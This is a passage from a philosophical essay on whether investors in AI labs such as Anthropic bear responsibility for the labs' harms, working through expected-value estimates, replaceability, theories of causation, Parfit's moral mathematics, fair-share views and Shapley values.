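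The effect of the last $50,000 can't be inferred from the effect of the whole $80 billion, because a lab spends its money on the most urgent things first. The Business Times reports that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of almost $17 billion. Its revenue therefore nearly covered its operating costs, and the offering mostly paid for expansion and insurance. If the last dollar adds a tenth as much risk as the average dollar, the subscriber's expected deaths fall from 5 to 0.5. The last dollar could also add more risk than average if it allowed a training run that the lab would otherwise have had to postpone.

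The expected difference also depends on whether the money makes things better or worse. It could do harm by paying for more powerful models sooner and by pushing rivals to hurry. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) reports that on the day Anthropic set its IPO price, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking. He also questioned whether either company fully understood the other's safety practices. Altman competes with Anthropic, but the race he described includes his own company.

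The money could also do good if it pays for safety research that other labs copy, or keeps a careful lab important enough for governments to listen to it. The same investment can do both good and harm, so the investor needs to estimate the difference between the two.

Suppose the subscriber thinks there is a 60% chance that the $80 billion raises the risk by 0.1 percentage point and a 40% chance that it lowers it by the same amount. The two possibilities nearly cancel out, and at an r of 0.95 her investment causes one expected death. Swapping the percentages would change that to one expected life saved, and a single conversation could change her estimate that much.

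An investment that will probably do good can still be harmful in expectation, because the less likely harm may be larger than the benefit. If she sees a 60% chance that the lab lowers the risk by 0.1 point and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 0.3, the result is 3 expected deaths.

### Whether to trust the answer

Norcross recalls a television interview about the rumour that a new particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A physicist said there was nothing to worry about, because the chance was no more than one in ten million. This shocked Norcross, because with 7 billion people on the planet, a one in ten million chance of killing everyone amounts to 700 expected deaths.

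Norcross tells the story to show how badly people handle small probabilities, but it also shows how easily someone can make one up. People who claimed to know told him that the physicist's figure was wildly wrong and that there was no reason to assign any positive probability. Norcross suspects that the physicist picked a number that sounded close enough to zero. If the physicist had said one in ten trillion, which sounds much the same on television, the expected number of deaths would have been less than 0.001.

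The investor's calculation has the same weakness. If she thinks r could be anywhere from 0.95 to 0.999, and the effect of money on risk could be a hundred times smaller or larger than assumed, her answer ranges from 0.001 to 500 deaths. She still has to decide whether the lab does harm or good. If she also counts the people who would never be born after a catastrophe, she can multiply the result by almost any number.

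One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities has serious drawbacks for rational decisions. One drawback here is that whether the danger counts would depend on whether we looked at the investors one at a time or all together. The subscriber might ignore a chance of one in 1.6 billion, but 80,000 people investing $1 million each would together add a chance of one in 20,000, even with r still at 0.95, and few people would ignore that chance of the world ending.

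Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argues for counting such chances. A tiny risk of a minor harm may be negligible, but a tiny risk of catastrophe is not, because the number of people affected makes up for the small chance. That seems right when we roughly know the size of a risk, but it helps less when we don't know whether an act raises or lowers the risk. Hedden notes that caring about long-term effects raises the cluelessness problem, which James Lenman described in 2000. We can't foresee most of the distant consequences of any act, and they may outweigh the ones we can foresee.

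It would be a mistake to invest, or refuse to, because the calculation gave 5 rather than minus 5. But parts of the calculation are more reliable than the total. For example, an investor choosing between two equally dangerous labs can compare their replacement rates without knowing how dangerous they are. The calculation also shows that, when the possible harm is vast, an investor can't conclude that her investment did no significant harm just because the lab would have raised nearly all of the money anyway. She also has to assume that the rest of the money hardly affects the risk, and she should have to defend that assumption separately.

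The investor also can't settle the question by waiting to see how things turn out. Kagan points out that most acts that are wrong on an expected-value calculation do no damage in the end, so the world's survival won't show that the risk was worth taking.

### The sum for each of the four investors

The early backer's estimate is the largest and the least certain. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the lab's existence raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, and divide that effect evenly over its first $124 million. At an r of 0.8, the $2 million that nobody would have replaced accounts for about 129,000 expected deaths, or as many lives saved if the lab lowers the risk by the same amount. But the lab would almost certainly have opened with $122 million too. If there was only a one in a thousand chance that the shortfall would have stopped it, the figure drops to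 8,000. He should ask the founders how much they needed to start and how much others had already promised, because those two facts could change his answer more than a better estimate of r.

The estimate of 5 expected deaths from the subscriber's investment is probably too high for an offering with so much unmet demand, even if the assumed risk is right. She can reasonably claim that her effect is small, but not that it is zero unless she knows the banks ignored orders like hers.

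The market buyer affects the lab through its share price. On the earlier estimate, his $10,000 order adds about $1,500 to the value of the shares reserved for staff. Counting that as cash gives 0.15 expected deaths, which is three times the subscriber's figure per dollar. The fact that the lab received none of his money is therefore a poor reason to count his effect as zero. The estimate doesn't prove that buying on the exchange is worse, because the subscriber's purchase also supports the price if she keeps the shares, and the market buyer's effect may fade long before the lab hands out most of its stock.

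The same method works for the pension fund's larger stake. If the fund holds $50 million of the lab's shares, its upper figure is 5,000 times the market buyer's, or 750 expected deaths. If only a hundredth of the effect on the price lasts, that falls to 7.5. Even if the trustees believe neither number, the fund can't use the small shareholder's excuse that his stake is tiny.

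## Deciding whether a replaceable investor is a cause

Suppose the IPO subscriber could prove that r was exactly 1 in her case, so that her expected difference was zero. Her $1 million would still have gone to the lab and helped pay for its computers. If the lab used those computers to train a model that did great harm, she could still have played a part in causing that harm, even though it would have happened without her.

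Someone who uses the replaceability defence to argue "the lab would have had the money anyway, so I didn't cause what it did" assumes, often without noticing, that a cause always makes a difference to whether its effect happens. That assumption gives absurd results in some well-known cases, and the case of a replaceable investor closely resembles them.

### Two assassins and the but-for test

Lawyers call the simplest version of the assumption the but-for test. An act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. The test works well when one driver hits one pedestrian.

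The but-for test fails when two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, so by this test neither caused the death. This is overdetermination, where more contributions occur than were needed for the outcome.

Now suppose that only one assassin fires, while his partner waits behind him with orders to shoot if he loses his nerve. This is preemption, in which one contribution produces the outcome and a backup that would otherwise have produced it goes unused. The victim would again have died anyway, so the shooter doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, notes that philosophers usually take such results as evidence against the test rather than as evidence that the shooter is innocent.

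The philosopher David Lewis tried to repair the test by applying it one step at a time. He counted an act as a cause if a chain of steps, each depending on the one before, connects it to the outcome. Once the partner has lowered his gun, the victim's death depends on the bullet in the air, and the bullet would not be there without the shot. This solves the case where the partner never fires, but not the case where both men fire and one bullet arrives first, because the slower bullet is already on its way and would kill the victim if the faster one vanished.

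Lewis's account also implies that people can cause an outcome by trying to prevent it. Gunnemyr imagines hiding a friend's car keys to stop her from going for a pointless drive, but she hot-wires the car and drives anyway. The drive depended on the hot-wiring, and the hot-wiring depended on the missing keys, so on Lewis's account hiding the keys caused the drive. An investor who turns a lab down could be in the same position. If his refusal leads the founders to call the next investor on their list, and that investor funds the lab, then on this account his refusal caused the lab to open. A critic who wants to show that investing is worse than refusing needs a better account of causation.

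### Which case each investor resembles

The investor who bought shares in the lab's IPO resembles the assassin who fired, because the lab received her money and not that of the next buyer in the queue, who would have got the shares if she hadn't bought them.

In a private round, two investors might each wire $10 million for the last place, and the lab might keep the transfer that arrives first and return the other. This is also preemption, but it resembles the case of the two bullets more than the case of the partner who went home.

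When a round raises more than the lab needs, the lab's opening is overdetermined. Suppose a lab needs $120 million to open, and 81 investors put in $2 million each, for a total of $162 million. Any 60 of them would have been enough. All 81 have paid, so nobody is waiting in reserve, and the lab would still have opened if any one of them had stayed out.

The early backer may be in both situations. If his lab could have opened with less than the $124 million it raised, the round was overdetermined. If a venture capital firm was ready to take his place, the round also had an unused backup.

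The classification depends on which outcome we mean. The subscriber preempted another buyer when she bought her 12,000 shares. But she also added to a surplus, because the lab already had a large cash reserve. The lab mixed her money with that reserve, so nobody can find out whether her dollars or older ones paid for a particular computer.

The market buyer may not be on the causal path at all, because he paid another shareholder, perhaps one who had funded the lab, rather than the lab itself. He and the index holder can't have caused anything the lab did before they bought. Tiefensee (2019), in *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, makes the same point about climate change. If earlier drivers had triggered it 40 years ago, a drive today would not be among its causes, though it could still be a cause of further warming. Similarly, the two investors can be causes only of what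 the lab does after they buy, and only through effects such as a higher share price.

### Three accounts that count redundant investors as causes

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is at least an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Suppose Martin is one of the 81 investors. His $2 million is insufficient to open the lab. He and any 59 of the others form a group that is sufficient, but would not be without him. The group is unnecessary, since many other groups of 60 could have opened the lab. Martin is therefore an INUS condition of the opening, and so is everybody else who paid.

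In discussing drivers, Tiefensee says we should look at smaller groups that are just large enough to produce the outcome. If we look only at the full group, nobody in it is necessary, so nobody is a cause and the outcome has no causes at all, which she thinks is plainly wrong. The same reply applies to the objection that the real group has 81 members and doesn't need Martin.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test, called NESS, from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, all of which must actually have occurred. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) puts the test into equations, which make clear that only one sufficient set has to need the contribution, whatever other sufficient sets there are. Martin passes because he and 59 others did pay. The IPO subscriber passes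 too. The next buyer in the queue fails because he never paid for the subscriber's shares, so his payment can't be part of a set of conditions that occurred.

Halpern objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". In an example that Wright also discusses, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright replies that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern asks where such additions stop, because we could also require that Pamela was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. The investor whose transfer arrived too late raises the same problem. His $10 million and the rest of the round look sufficient to fund the lab, unless we add that the lab had to keep his money.

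Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, avoid this problem by starting with an explicit model. The model lists the facts that could have been different, with equations for how each depends on the others. For Martin's round, each investor has a variable that is 1 if he pays and 0 if he doesn't, and the lab opens if the sum is at least 60. An act can be a cause if the outcome depends on it under some contingency, meaning after we change some of the other variables. If we set 21 of the other investors to 0, the lab opens only if Martin pays, so he is a cause.

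Without a further condition, the next buyer in the queue would also be a cause, because the sale would have depended on his order if the subscriber had not placed one. Halpern and Pearl therefore require the act to produce the outcome even if the steps in between keep their actual values. The lab did not receive the next buyer's money for these shares. If we hold that fixed and remove the subscriber, his order brings the lab nothing, so he is not a cause. The subscriber passes the same test because the lab did receive her money.

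This works only if the model includes a variable for whose money the lab received. In a model with just the two orders and the sale, both buyers would be causes. Halpern compares this to a murder trial, where the side on which the bullet entered may show who fired the fatal shot. For a public offering, the banks' allocation records show whose money the lab received.

The model also has to specify what the other investors could have done. Wright describes two polluters who discharge 15 and 13 units of waste into a river, where 14 units are enough to cause injury. Suppose, similarly, that a lab needs $14 million to open and receives $15 million from a fund and $13 million from a private investor. If the fund could only have invested the whole $15 million or nothing, the private investor is not a cause, because his money would have made no difference either way. But if the fund could have invested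 $4 million instead, the lab would then have needed his $13 million, and he is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition. So whether he helped cause the lab to open may depend on another investor's minimum stake.

These accounts can count even the lab's landlord and electricity company as causes, because each can be a necessary part of a sufficient set. An investor can therefore concede that he is a cause without conceding that he did anything wrong.

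### How far a contribution was from being pivotal

On all these accounts, an investor either is a cause or isn't. In Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, causes can have different degrees of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

k is the smallest number of changes that would make the contribution pivotal. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote for her decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of 1.

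In the round with 81 investors, 21 of the others would have to stay away before Martin became pivotal, so his k is 21 and his degree of responsibility is 1/22, or about 4.5%.

| Equal investors who paid, with 60 needed | k | Degree of responsibility for each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 61 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 81 | 21 | 1/22 |
| 120 | 60 | 1/61 |

These degrees are not shares of the outcome, which would add up to 1. The 60 investors in the top row have a degree of 1 each, for a total of 60, and the degrees of the 81 investors add up to about 3.7. Dividing a harm among investors therefore requires another method.

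Halpern admits that the formula is naive and suggests that in some contexts 1/2<sup>k</sup> may fit our intuitions better. That would cut Martin's degree from 1 in 22 to about 1 in 2.1 million. Halpern cites experiments in which people's judgments of responsibility seemed to roughly match the original formula, but later work suggests that people also consider how many different changes would make someone pivotal.

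The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose a lab needs $100 million and receives $150 million from a fund and $10,000 from a friend of the founders. If the fund could have invested slightly less than $100 million, one change would make the friend's money pivotal, so his degree is 1/2. The fund's degree is 1, only twice the friend's, although it paid 15,000 times as much. Halpern considers giving people different weights to deal with such cases, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

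For the IPO subscriber, the result depends on which contingencies we allow. If we may hold fixed the fact that the next buyer's order brought in no money, then the lab's receipt of this $1 million depended on her, and her degree of responsibility is 1. A defender will object that the banks would certainly have filled another order. If we accept this, everyone else in the queue has to be removed before the money depends on her. With nine buyers waiting, each ready to take all her shares, her degree is 1/10. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in a simpler example of preemption, with a single backup, where the degree is either 1 or 1/2. The formula doesn't settle whether being easy to replace reduces her responsibility, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

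Martin knew less when he paid than we know now. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they think possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle is loaded, a marksman who thinks each rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose Martin thought the round was equally likely to end with 60, 61 or 81 investors. His degree of blame for the opening is then the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/22, or about 0.52. The 20 investors he didn't expect don't reduce it to 1/22.

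A critic may also ask what Martin should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without checking his blood pressure. The doctor's blame is low judged by what he believed, but high judged by what he would have learned from the check. An investor who could have asked the founders how much money others had promised is in a similar position. These degrees of blame aren't moral verdicts, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which they think moral judgement requires.

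### Whether causing harm matters if it makes no difference

A defender of the investor can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't matter morally. The philosopher Christopher Kutz examines the principle that a person is accountable for a harm only if he made a difference to it. Gunnemyr reports that Kutz applies it to the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. No ordinary airman made a difference to the devastation, so under this principle each of them could ask the survivors why they blamed him. Kutz still holds the airmen accountable because they took part, so he doesn't need to show that each of them caused the deaths.

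Kutz also doubts that a cleverer definition of causation would help. One could describe the bombing in such detail that every airman made a difference to exactly which bombing occurred. But an airman who refused to fly made a difference to that too, and it would be absurd to hold him accountable for the deaths. Kutz thinks we can learn nothing about ethics from this kind of solution, even if it satisfies a metaphysician.

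The investor's case illustrates his point. Suppose the IPO subscriber is certain that somebody else would take her shares and behave exactly as she would. She can refuse to invest, or she can invest and give her first-day gain of about $171,000 to a hospital. Refusing protects nobody from the lab and deprives the hospital of the money. If she still ought to refuse because investing would make her a cause of the lab's harms, she has to treat not being a cause as more important than helping the patients.

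This is a good argument that making a difference matters more than being a cause, but it doesn't show that being a cause is irrelevant. An assassin whose partner is ready to shoot could also give his fee to a hospital, and most of us would still think he was responsible for the death.

Tiefensee argues that redundant contributors are responsible even if consequences are what matter. Her example involves four drivers, but it works as well with investors. Suppose a lab needs $30 million, and four backers give it $10 million, $10 million, $15 million and $20 million. One of the $10 million backers says that the $15 million and $20 million stakes would have been enough without him. He is right, but each of the others can also point to a group that gave enough without him. These groups differ only in who belongs to them, so Tiefensee thinks it would be arbitrary to hold one group responsible and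 excuse another, which means that either all four backers are responsible or none is.

Tiefensee argues that all the backers are responsible, starting with a case where only two of them invest. If the lab had received only the $20 million stake and one $10 million stake, it would have needed both, and both backers would clearly be responsible. She finds it implausible that this pair should lose all their responsibility because the other two backers also invested.

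A defender can reply that the original pair were responsible because the lab needed each of them, and that it no longer does. Tiefensee offers an intuition against this reply but no proof. But the same intuition makes us hold both assassins responsible when they fire together, so a defender who rejects it has to give up that judgment too. Tiefensee's argument may apply even more strongly to the IPO subscriber, who can't point to another group that paid for her shares, only to someone who would have.

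In *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, Torpman (2024) applies a similar idea to decisions people have yet to make. He argues that someone can have a reason to avoid contributing causally to harm even if her act would make no difference. If he is right, the subscriber had such a reason before she placed her order, although it may have been weaker than her reasons to invest.

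Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees don't think that being a cause is enough for responsibility. On their account, as Gunnemyr describes it, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if he meets three conditions:

- He acted intentionally.
- His act was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
- He had a reasonable opportunity to avoid being responsible for the outcome.

The last condition matters most for a replaceable investor. The subscriber had no opportunity to stop the lab from getting the money, but she could easily have avoided helping to supply it by leaving her $1 million in the bank. She therefore meets all three conditions for the funding, however many buyers were waiting. A worker whose employer enrols him in the pension fund and gives him no choice of investments probably fails the last condition. The fund's trustees don't have his excuse, because they could have asked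 for an index without the lab.

Gunnemyr thinks the NESS test counts too many things as causes. He borrows the example of an engineer who flips a switch, sending a late train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, and the train arrives exactly as late as it would have anyway. The test seems wrong to count the engineer as a cause of the late arrival, but it does so because flipping the switch was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for it. An investor might say he is like the engineer, since the lab would have got the money anyway and he only changed which account it came from. But the investor supplies the money himself, whereas the engineer does nothing to move the train.

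Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg's solution is that an act can contribute to an outcome by making it more secure, meaning further from not happening. In Martin's round, 22 of the 81 investors would have to drop out before the lab failed to open, compared with only 21 if he hadn't invested. He made the opening slightly harder to prevent, even though it would have happened without him. The engineer, by contrast, doesn't make the train's late arrival any more secure. On this view, an investor has a reason not to make a harmful outcome more secure, but the reason may be weak, and a difference of one dropout is a small consideration next to a large profit.

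Blame also depends on the investor's attitude. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr argues that a person is blameworthy for an outcome only if it came about partly because he cared too little about what mattered. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023) examine this kind of blame for actions, omissions and outcomes in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*. Gunnemyr's condition would excuse an investor who looked hard at the lab's safety record and made an honest mistake, but not one who never looked because he assumed that someone else would fund the lab anyway.

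### The decisions the lab makes in between

The outcomes discussed so far have mostly been a lab getting its money or opening, and neither is a harm. Before anyone suffers, the lab's managers have to decide what to build, how carefully to test it and whether to release it, and other people may then decide to misuse it.

The law sometimes treats another person's later, free decision as breaking the connection between an earlier act and a harm. In an example Halpern bases on Hart and Honoré, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob then carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but if he throws it to start a fire, the law doesn't treat her as a cause.

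An investor can't fairly compare himself to Anne, and the lab to the malicious Bob, if the lab does what it told investors it would do. The IPO subscriber paid for the lab to train more powerful models, and a lab that causes harm through haste resembles the careless Bob. The comparison is better if managers secretly abandon safety commitments that the investor had good reason to believe, or if a criminal steals a model and uses it in an attack. Even then, the investor can't claim surprise at a danger he already knew about. Amodei's 25% estimate, for instance, included severe misuse of AI.

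Halpern explains the legal rule in terms of normality. Under his refined definition, we may test whether an act was a cause only by imagining situations at least as normal as what actually happened. Normality depends on how often things happen, moral rules and agreed conventions. He warns that people could dismiss almost any causal claim by choosing a convenient standard of normality. Investors who call a lab's conduct abnormal should therefore be able to show that they expected something else when they invested.

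The lab's free choice doesn't seem enough to clear the investor of responsibility. If it were, he wouldn't need the replaceability defence, because that choice would clear him even if he had been the lab's only investor. Someone who hires an assassin is still responsible even though the assassin was free to refuse. Unlike that client, an investor normally doesn't want the harm, but both pay for a project knowing something about what it may do.

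The managers' decisions do make it harder to connect a particular investment to a particular harm. A critic has to show both that the subscriber helped cause the lab to have more money and that the money helped cause a careless release. The second step is needed because the managers might have released the same model on the same day with less money.

This gives the early backer more of an excuse than it gives the subscriber. Five years of decisions separate his $10 million from anything the lab releases in 2026, and some of them, such as seeking money from the Gulf, reversed the company's earlier positions. The subscriber could read 93 pages of risk factors shortly before she paid.

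## Dividing responsibility among many investors

Suppose ten investors each put $10 million into a lab, and sixty others would gladly have taken any of their places. The lab later does serious harm. Each of the ten can truthfully say, "The lab would have had the money without me." If that excuses each of them, it excuses them all, and nobody is responsible for having funded the lab. Yet the lab would not have existed if all seventy had stayed out.

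One way to avoid this result is to judge each investor as a member of the group. Another is to hold each investor responsible for a share of the harm, or of the duty to prevent it.

### From Glover's beans to Parfit's miners

In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each emptied one villager's plate, taking 100 beans. The next week, each bandit took one bean from every plate instead. Each still went home with 100 beans, but they left "pleased to have done no harm", as Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover.

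Glover calls his reply the principle of divisibility. According to Pomona College's notes, he contrasts gradual harms like this one with absolute thresholds, such as an election, where votes beyond a majority have no effect. An investment is like the beans if it lets a lab rent a few more chips, and like the extra votes if it takes a funding round further past its minimum.

Suppose a hundred bandits steal a hundred villagers' lunches, and another hundred bandits are waiting outside the village to replace any who leave. No single bandit can then save any food by leaving. Dividing the loss equally still makes each bandit responsible for one lunch. A critic who applies this reasoning to a replaceable investor has to explain why the investor's share of responsibility matters when withholding the money would have saved nobody.

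Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that such shares are a bad guide to what we should do. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them, and four are already going. You could join as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved, joining counts as saving 20 people, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners without you, so if you joined, ten people would die whom you could have saved.

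One way to repair the method is to subtract from your share whatever your joining takes from the other rescuers' shares. That gives the right answer for the fifth rescuer, but it fails if you are one of only four rescuers, all of them needed, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is 25, so you leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners die. Parfit concludes that we should compare what would happen if we acted with what would happen if we didn't. An investor makes the same mistake as the fifth rescuer if he squeezes into a careful lab's full funding round when he could have been the only backer of a small company that tests AI models.

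### Acts that are wrong only as part of a set

So far, Parfit's reasoning helps the defence. If an act harms people only when they would otherwise have been better off, an investor with an r of exactly 1 harms nobody through the lab's funding. By the same test, if two gunmen fire at once and either shot alone would have killed the victim, neither gunman harms him. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly, so he adds a principle that an act which harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

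The principle needs a rule for who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had no part in the killing. Parfit counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

This rule has an odd result for Anthropic's offering. The company would have raised less than it sought only if investors had withdrawn more than about $420 billion of their $500 billion in orders. The smallest group that could have withdrawn that much consists of the managers of the largest funds. The IPO subscriber is not in that group, even though her $1 million reached the lab and the banks left most of the large funds' orders unfilled.

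In some cases there is no single smallest group. If 81 equal investors fund a lab that needs only 60 of them, any 22 could have stopped it by not investing. In such cases, Parfit asks what each person had reason to believe. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart bound for wounded men in the desert, and you arrive with another pint when the cart is full. You have no reason to add yours, because the group is already large enough. The others did not act pointlessly, because they had no reason to expect you.

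Parfit's claim that a person has no reason to join a group that already has enough members applies only to groups that do good. Extending it to harmful groups would let an investor say that he has no reason to stay out of a lab with plenty of backers, but it would also mean that a gunman has no reason to hold back if he is sure that his partner will shoot the same victim. Parfit introduced the idea of a harmful set to condemn that gunman.

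Parfit later gave up the principle. In an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, writes that the mistake had been his own, and that we never need to appeal to what groups together do. He now explains what is wrong with the gunmen one at a time:

- If they fired together by coincidence, each had reason to think he was shortening the victim's life.
- If they had agreed to fire, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because neither would have gone ahead without the other.
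- If they had no agreement but each was certain of the other, the verdict depends on why they fired.

Firing squads are like the last case. Parfit adds that if there is any chance that enough others will hold back, each person should hold back too, as long as doing so requires no sacrifice. He admits that the case changes if holding back would require a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

Agreements between investors are fairly common in private rounds. Suppose two backers each promise $10 million on condition that the other does the same, and a venture capital firm then offers enough to replace either of them. Each backer can now say that his money made no difference, but when he made his promise, he was bringing in the other's $10 million as well as his own. The IPO subscriber made no such promise, so on Parfit's later view, the case against her funding the lab rests on whatever small expected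 difference her order made.

The draft also warns against treating blame as a fixed quantity to be divided. Two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve only half the blame a lone murderer would. An investor with 80 partners therefore can't assume that he bears only an 81st of the blame he would bear alone.

Some philosophers have defended the principle that Parfit abandoned. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* reports an objection by Ben Eggleston, who thinks the principle commits Parfit to giving moral weight to mere participation, which doesn't fit his conclusion about the miners. Petersson (2004) replies that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if taking part has no moral weight of its own. If he is right, a critic can hold the ten investors responsible without claiming that a fifth rescuer on the platform does any good.

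### Owing a fair share whatever others do

Fair-share theories start from the duty rather than the harm. Each person owes a share of the restraint that would prevent a harm, or of the repairs afterwards, even when others neglect theirs. Glover found the appeal to fairness unpersuasive because someone who doesn't vote leaves nobody with more to do, unlike someone who stops pushing a broken-down car and makes the others push harder.

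Investing can be unfair even in Glover's sense, because investors who boycott a company make its shares slightly cheaper for everyone else. Someone who buys those shares on the market therefore profits from the boycotters' sacrifice. If nobody is boycotting the lab, the buyer takes advantage of no one, and the complaint has to be that he failed to do his part when hardly anyone else was doing theirs.

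Calculating a fair share also requires a basis for dividing the total. If the lab's backers together owed $1 billion in repairs, the early backer's bill would depend on the basis they chose.

| Basis for dividing $1 billion | The early backer's part |
|---|---|
| His $10 million out of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by mid-2026 | About $71,000 |
| His stake of roughly $2 billion out of a company worth $1.1 trillion | About $2 million |
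| His $10 million out of the $124 million in the first round | About $81 million |

The largest figure is more than a thousand times the smallest. Dividing by money raised treats every dollar as equally important, even though early dollars were much scarcer. Dividing by the value of the stakes assigns responsibility in proportion to what people gained. The third basis makes sense only if opening the lab was the wrong that needs repairing. None of the three depends on r, so an investor can't reduce his share of responsibility by showing that others would have paid in his place.

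In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy argued that the duty to do good belongs to everyone together, and that nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose a thousand investors owe $1 million each, and half refuse to pay. On Murphy's view, the others still owe only $1 million each, not $2 million. Many people think this requires too little of them. If two adults come across two drowning children and one adult walks away, few of us would say that the other has done enough after saving one child.

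Murphy limits how much people must sacrifice, but he doesn't specify what form the sacrifice should take. Within that limit, he thinks people should do as much good as they can, given what others are actually doing. If refusing to invest would achieve nothing, an investor may do better to buy the shares and give the profit to safety research. This is close to Tallinn's policy, which he describes as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. But Murphy was writing about duties to help, and a limit on how much good we must do doesn't give anyone permission to take part in a harm.

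Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, argues in *Fairness, Participation, and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015) that appeals to fairness don't explain why anyone should do his part in preventing a harm if doing it would be useless. She says we can blame someone for not doing his part only if his act would have been a way of helping to prevent the harm, which is what a person who calls the act useless denies. If refusing to take part would have been useless, it is hard to see what he failed to contribute.

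Nefsky's own answer, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help to bring about a result that doesn't depend on it, as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. When OpenAI was looking for $20 billion in late 2026, it was still unclear whether enough investors would hold back to leave it short. Turning the company down could therefore help to keep money from it, even if no single refusal was decisive. By the time the banks had six times the orders they needed for Anthropic's offering, however, it was very unlikely to fail, so Nefsky's answer gives the subscriber little reason to think that staying away would have helped to stop it. Staying away might have helped to keep the price down, because the price had not been settled.

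### What the Shapley value assigns to each investor

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the members of a group. If the members joined one at a time, each would be credited with whatever they added by joining. A member's share is the average of that credit across every possible order of joining.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are each willing to fund a lab, and money from any two of them is enough. Whoever invests second completes the funding the lab needs.

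| Order of joining | Who makes the difference |
|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | Ben |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | Carla |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | Ana |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | Carla |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | Ben |

Each of the three investors is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If all three invest, each can truthfully say the lab would have opened without her, but the method assigns her a third of the responsibility.

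The values always add up to the whole, unlike credit based on what would have happened otherwise. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges' votes to one. She would have lost without her own effort, or if either of the two judges had voted against her, so she and both judges can each claim full credit for the win.

With ten investors and sixty others who would have replaced them, whoever joins tenth makes the difference to whether the lab is funded. Each of the seventy is equally likely to be tenth, so each gets 1/70 of the responsibility. The ten who invested are therefore responsible for a seventh of the lab between them, and the sixty who invested nothing are responsible for the rest.

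That result follows from putting all seventy names on the list. If we list only the ten who invested, all ten are needed and each gets a tenth of the responsibility. Someone has to decide who is on the list before the method can divide responsibility among them.

For judging conduct, the list should contain people who acted, rather than everyone who was willing to. Some of the sixty willing people may never have heard of the lab, and giving them the same share of responsibility as someone who wired it $10 million treats what a person would have done as if he had done it. It also means that an investor's share falls to 1/700 if we discover another 630 willing people, although his own conduct hasn't changed. An investor who placed an order and got no stock did at least try to fund the lab, so he has a better claim to a place on the list than someone who only would have ordered. There is still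 some reason to include the willing, because they are why no single refusal could have stopped the lab and why anyone organising a boycott would have to win over 61 of the seventy.

The founders share responsibility too, since the money would have built nothing without them. If we treat them as one indispensable member, their joining makes the project possible whenever at least ten of the seventy funders have joined before them. This happens in 61 of their 71 possible positions in the joining order, so the founders get about 86% of the responsibility and each funder gets 1/497. When money is plentiful, most of the responsibility moves from the people who supply it to the people who can't be replaced. A replaceable investor may welcome that, but the early backer should check whether founders were scarcer than funders in 2021.

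The values needn't match what people paid. In the earlier example of a lab that needs $30 million and receives $10 million, $10 million, $15 million and $20 million, the largest backer gets half and the others get a sixth each. The $15 million backer gets no more than those who paid $10 million, because no group of backers needs his extra $5 million to reach $30 million.

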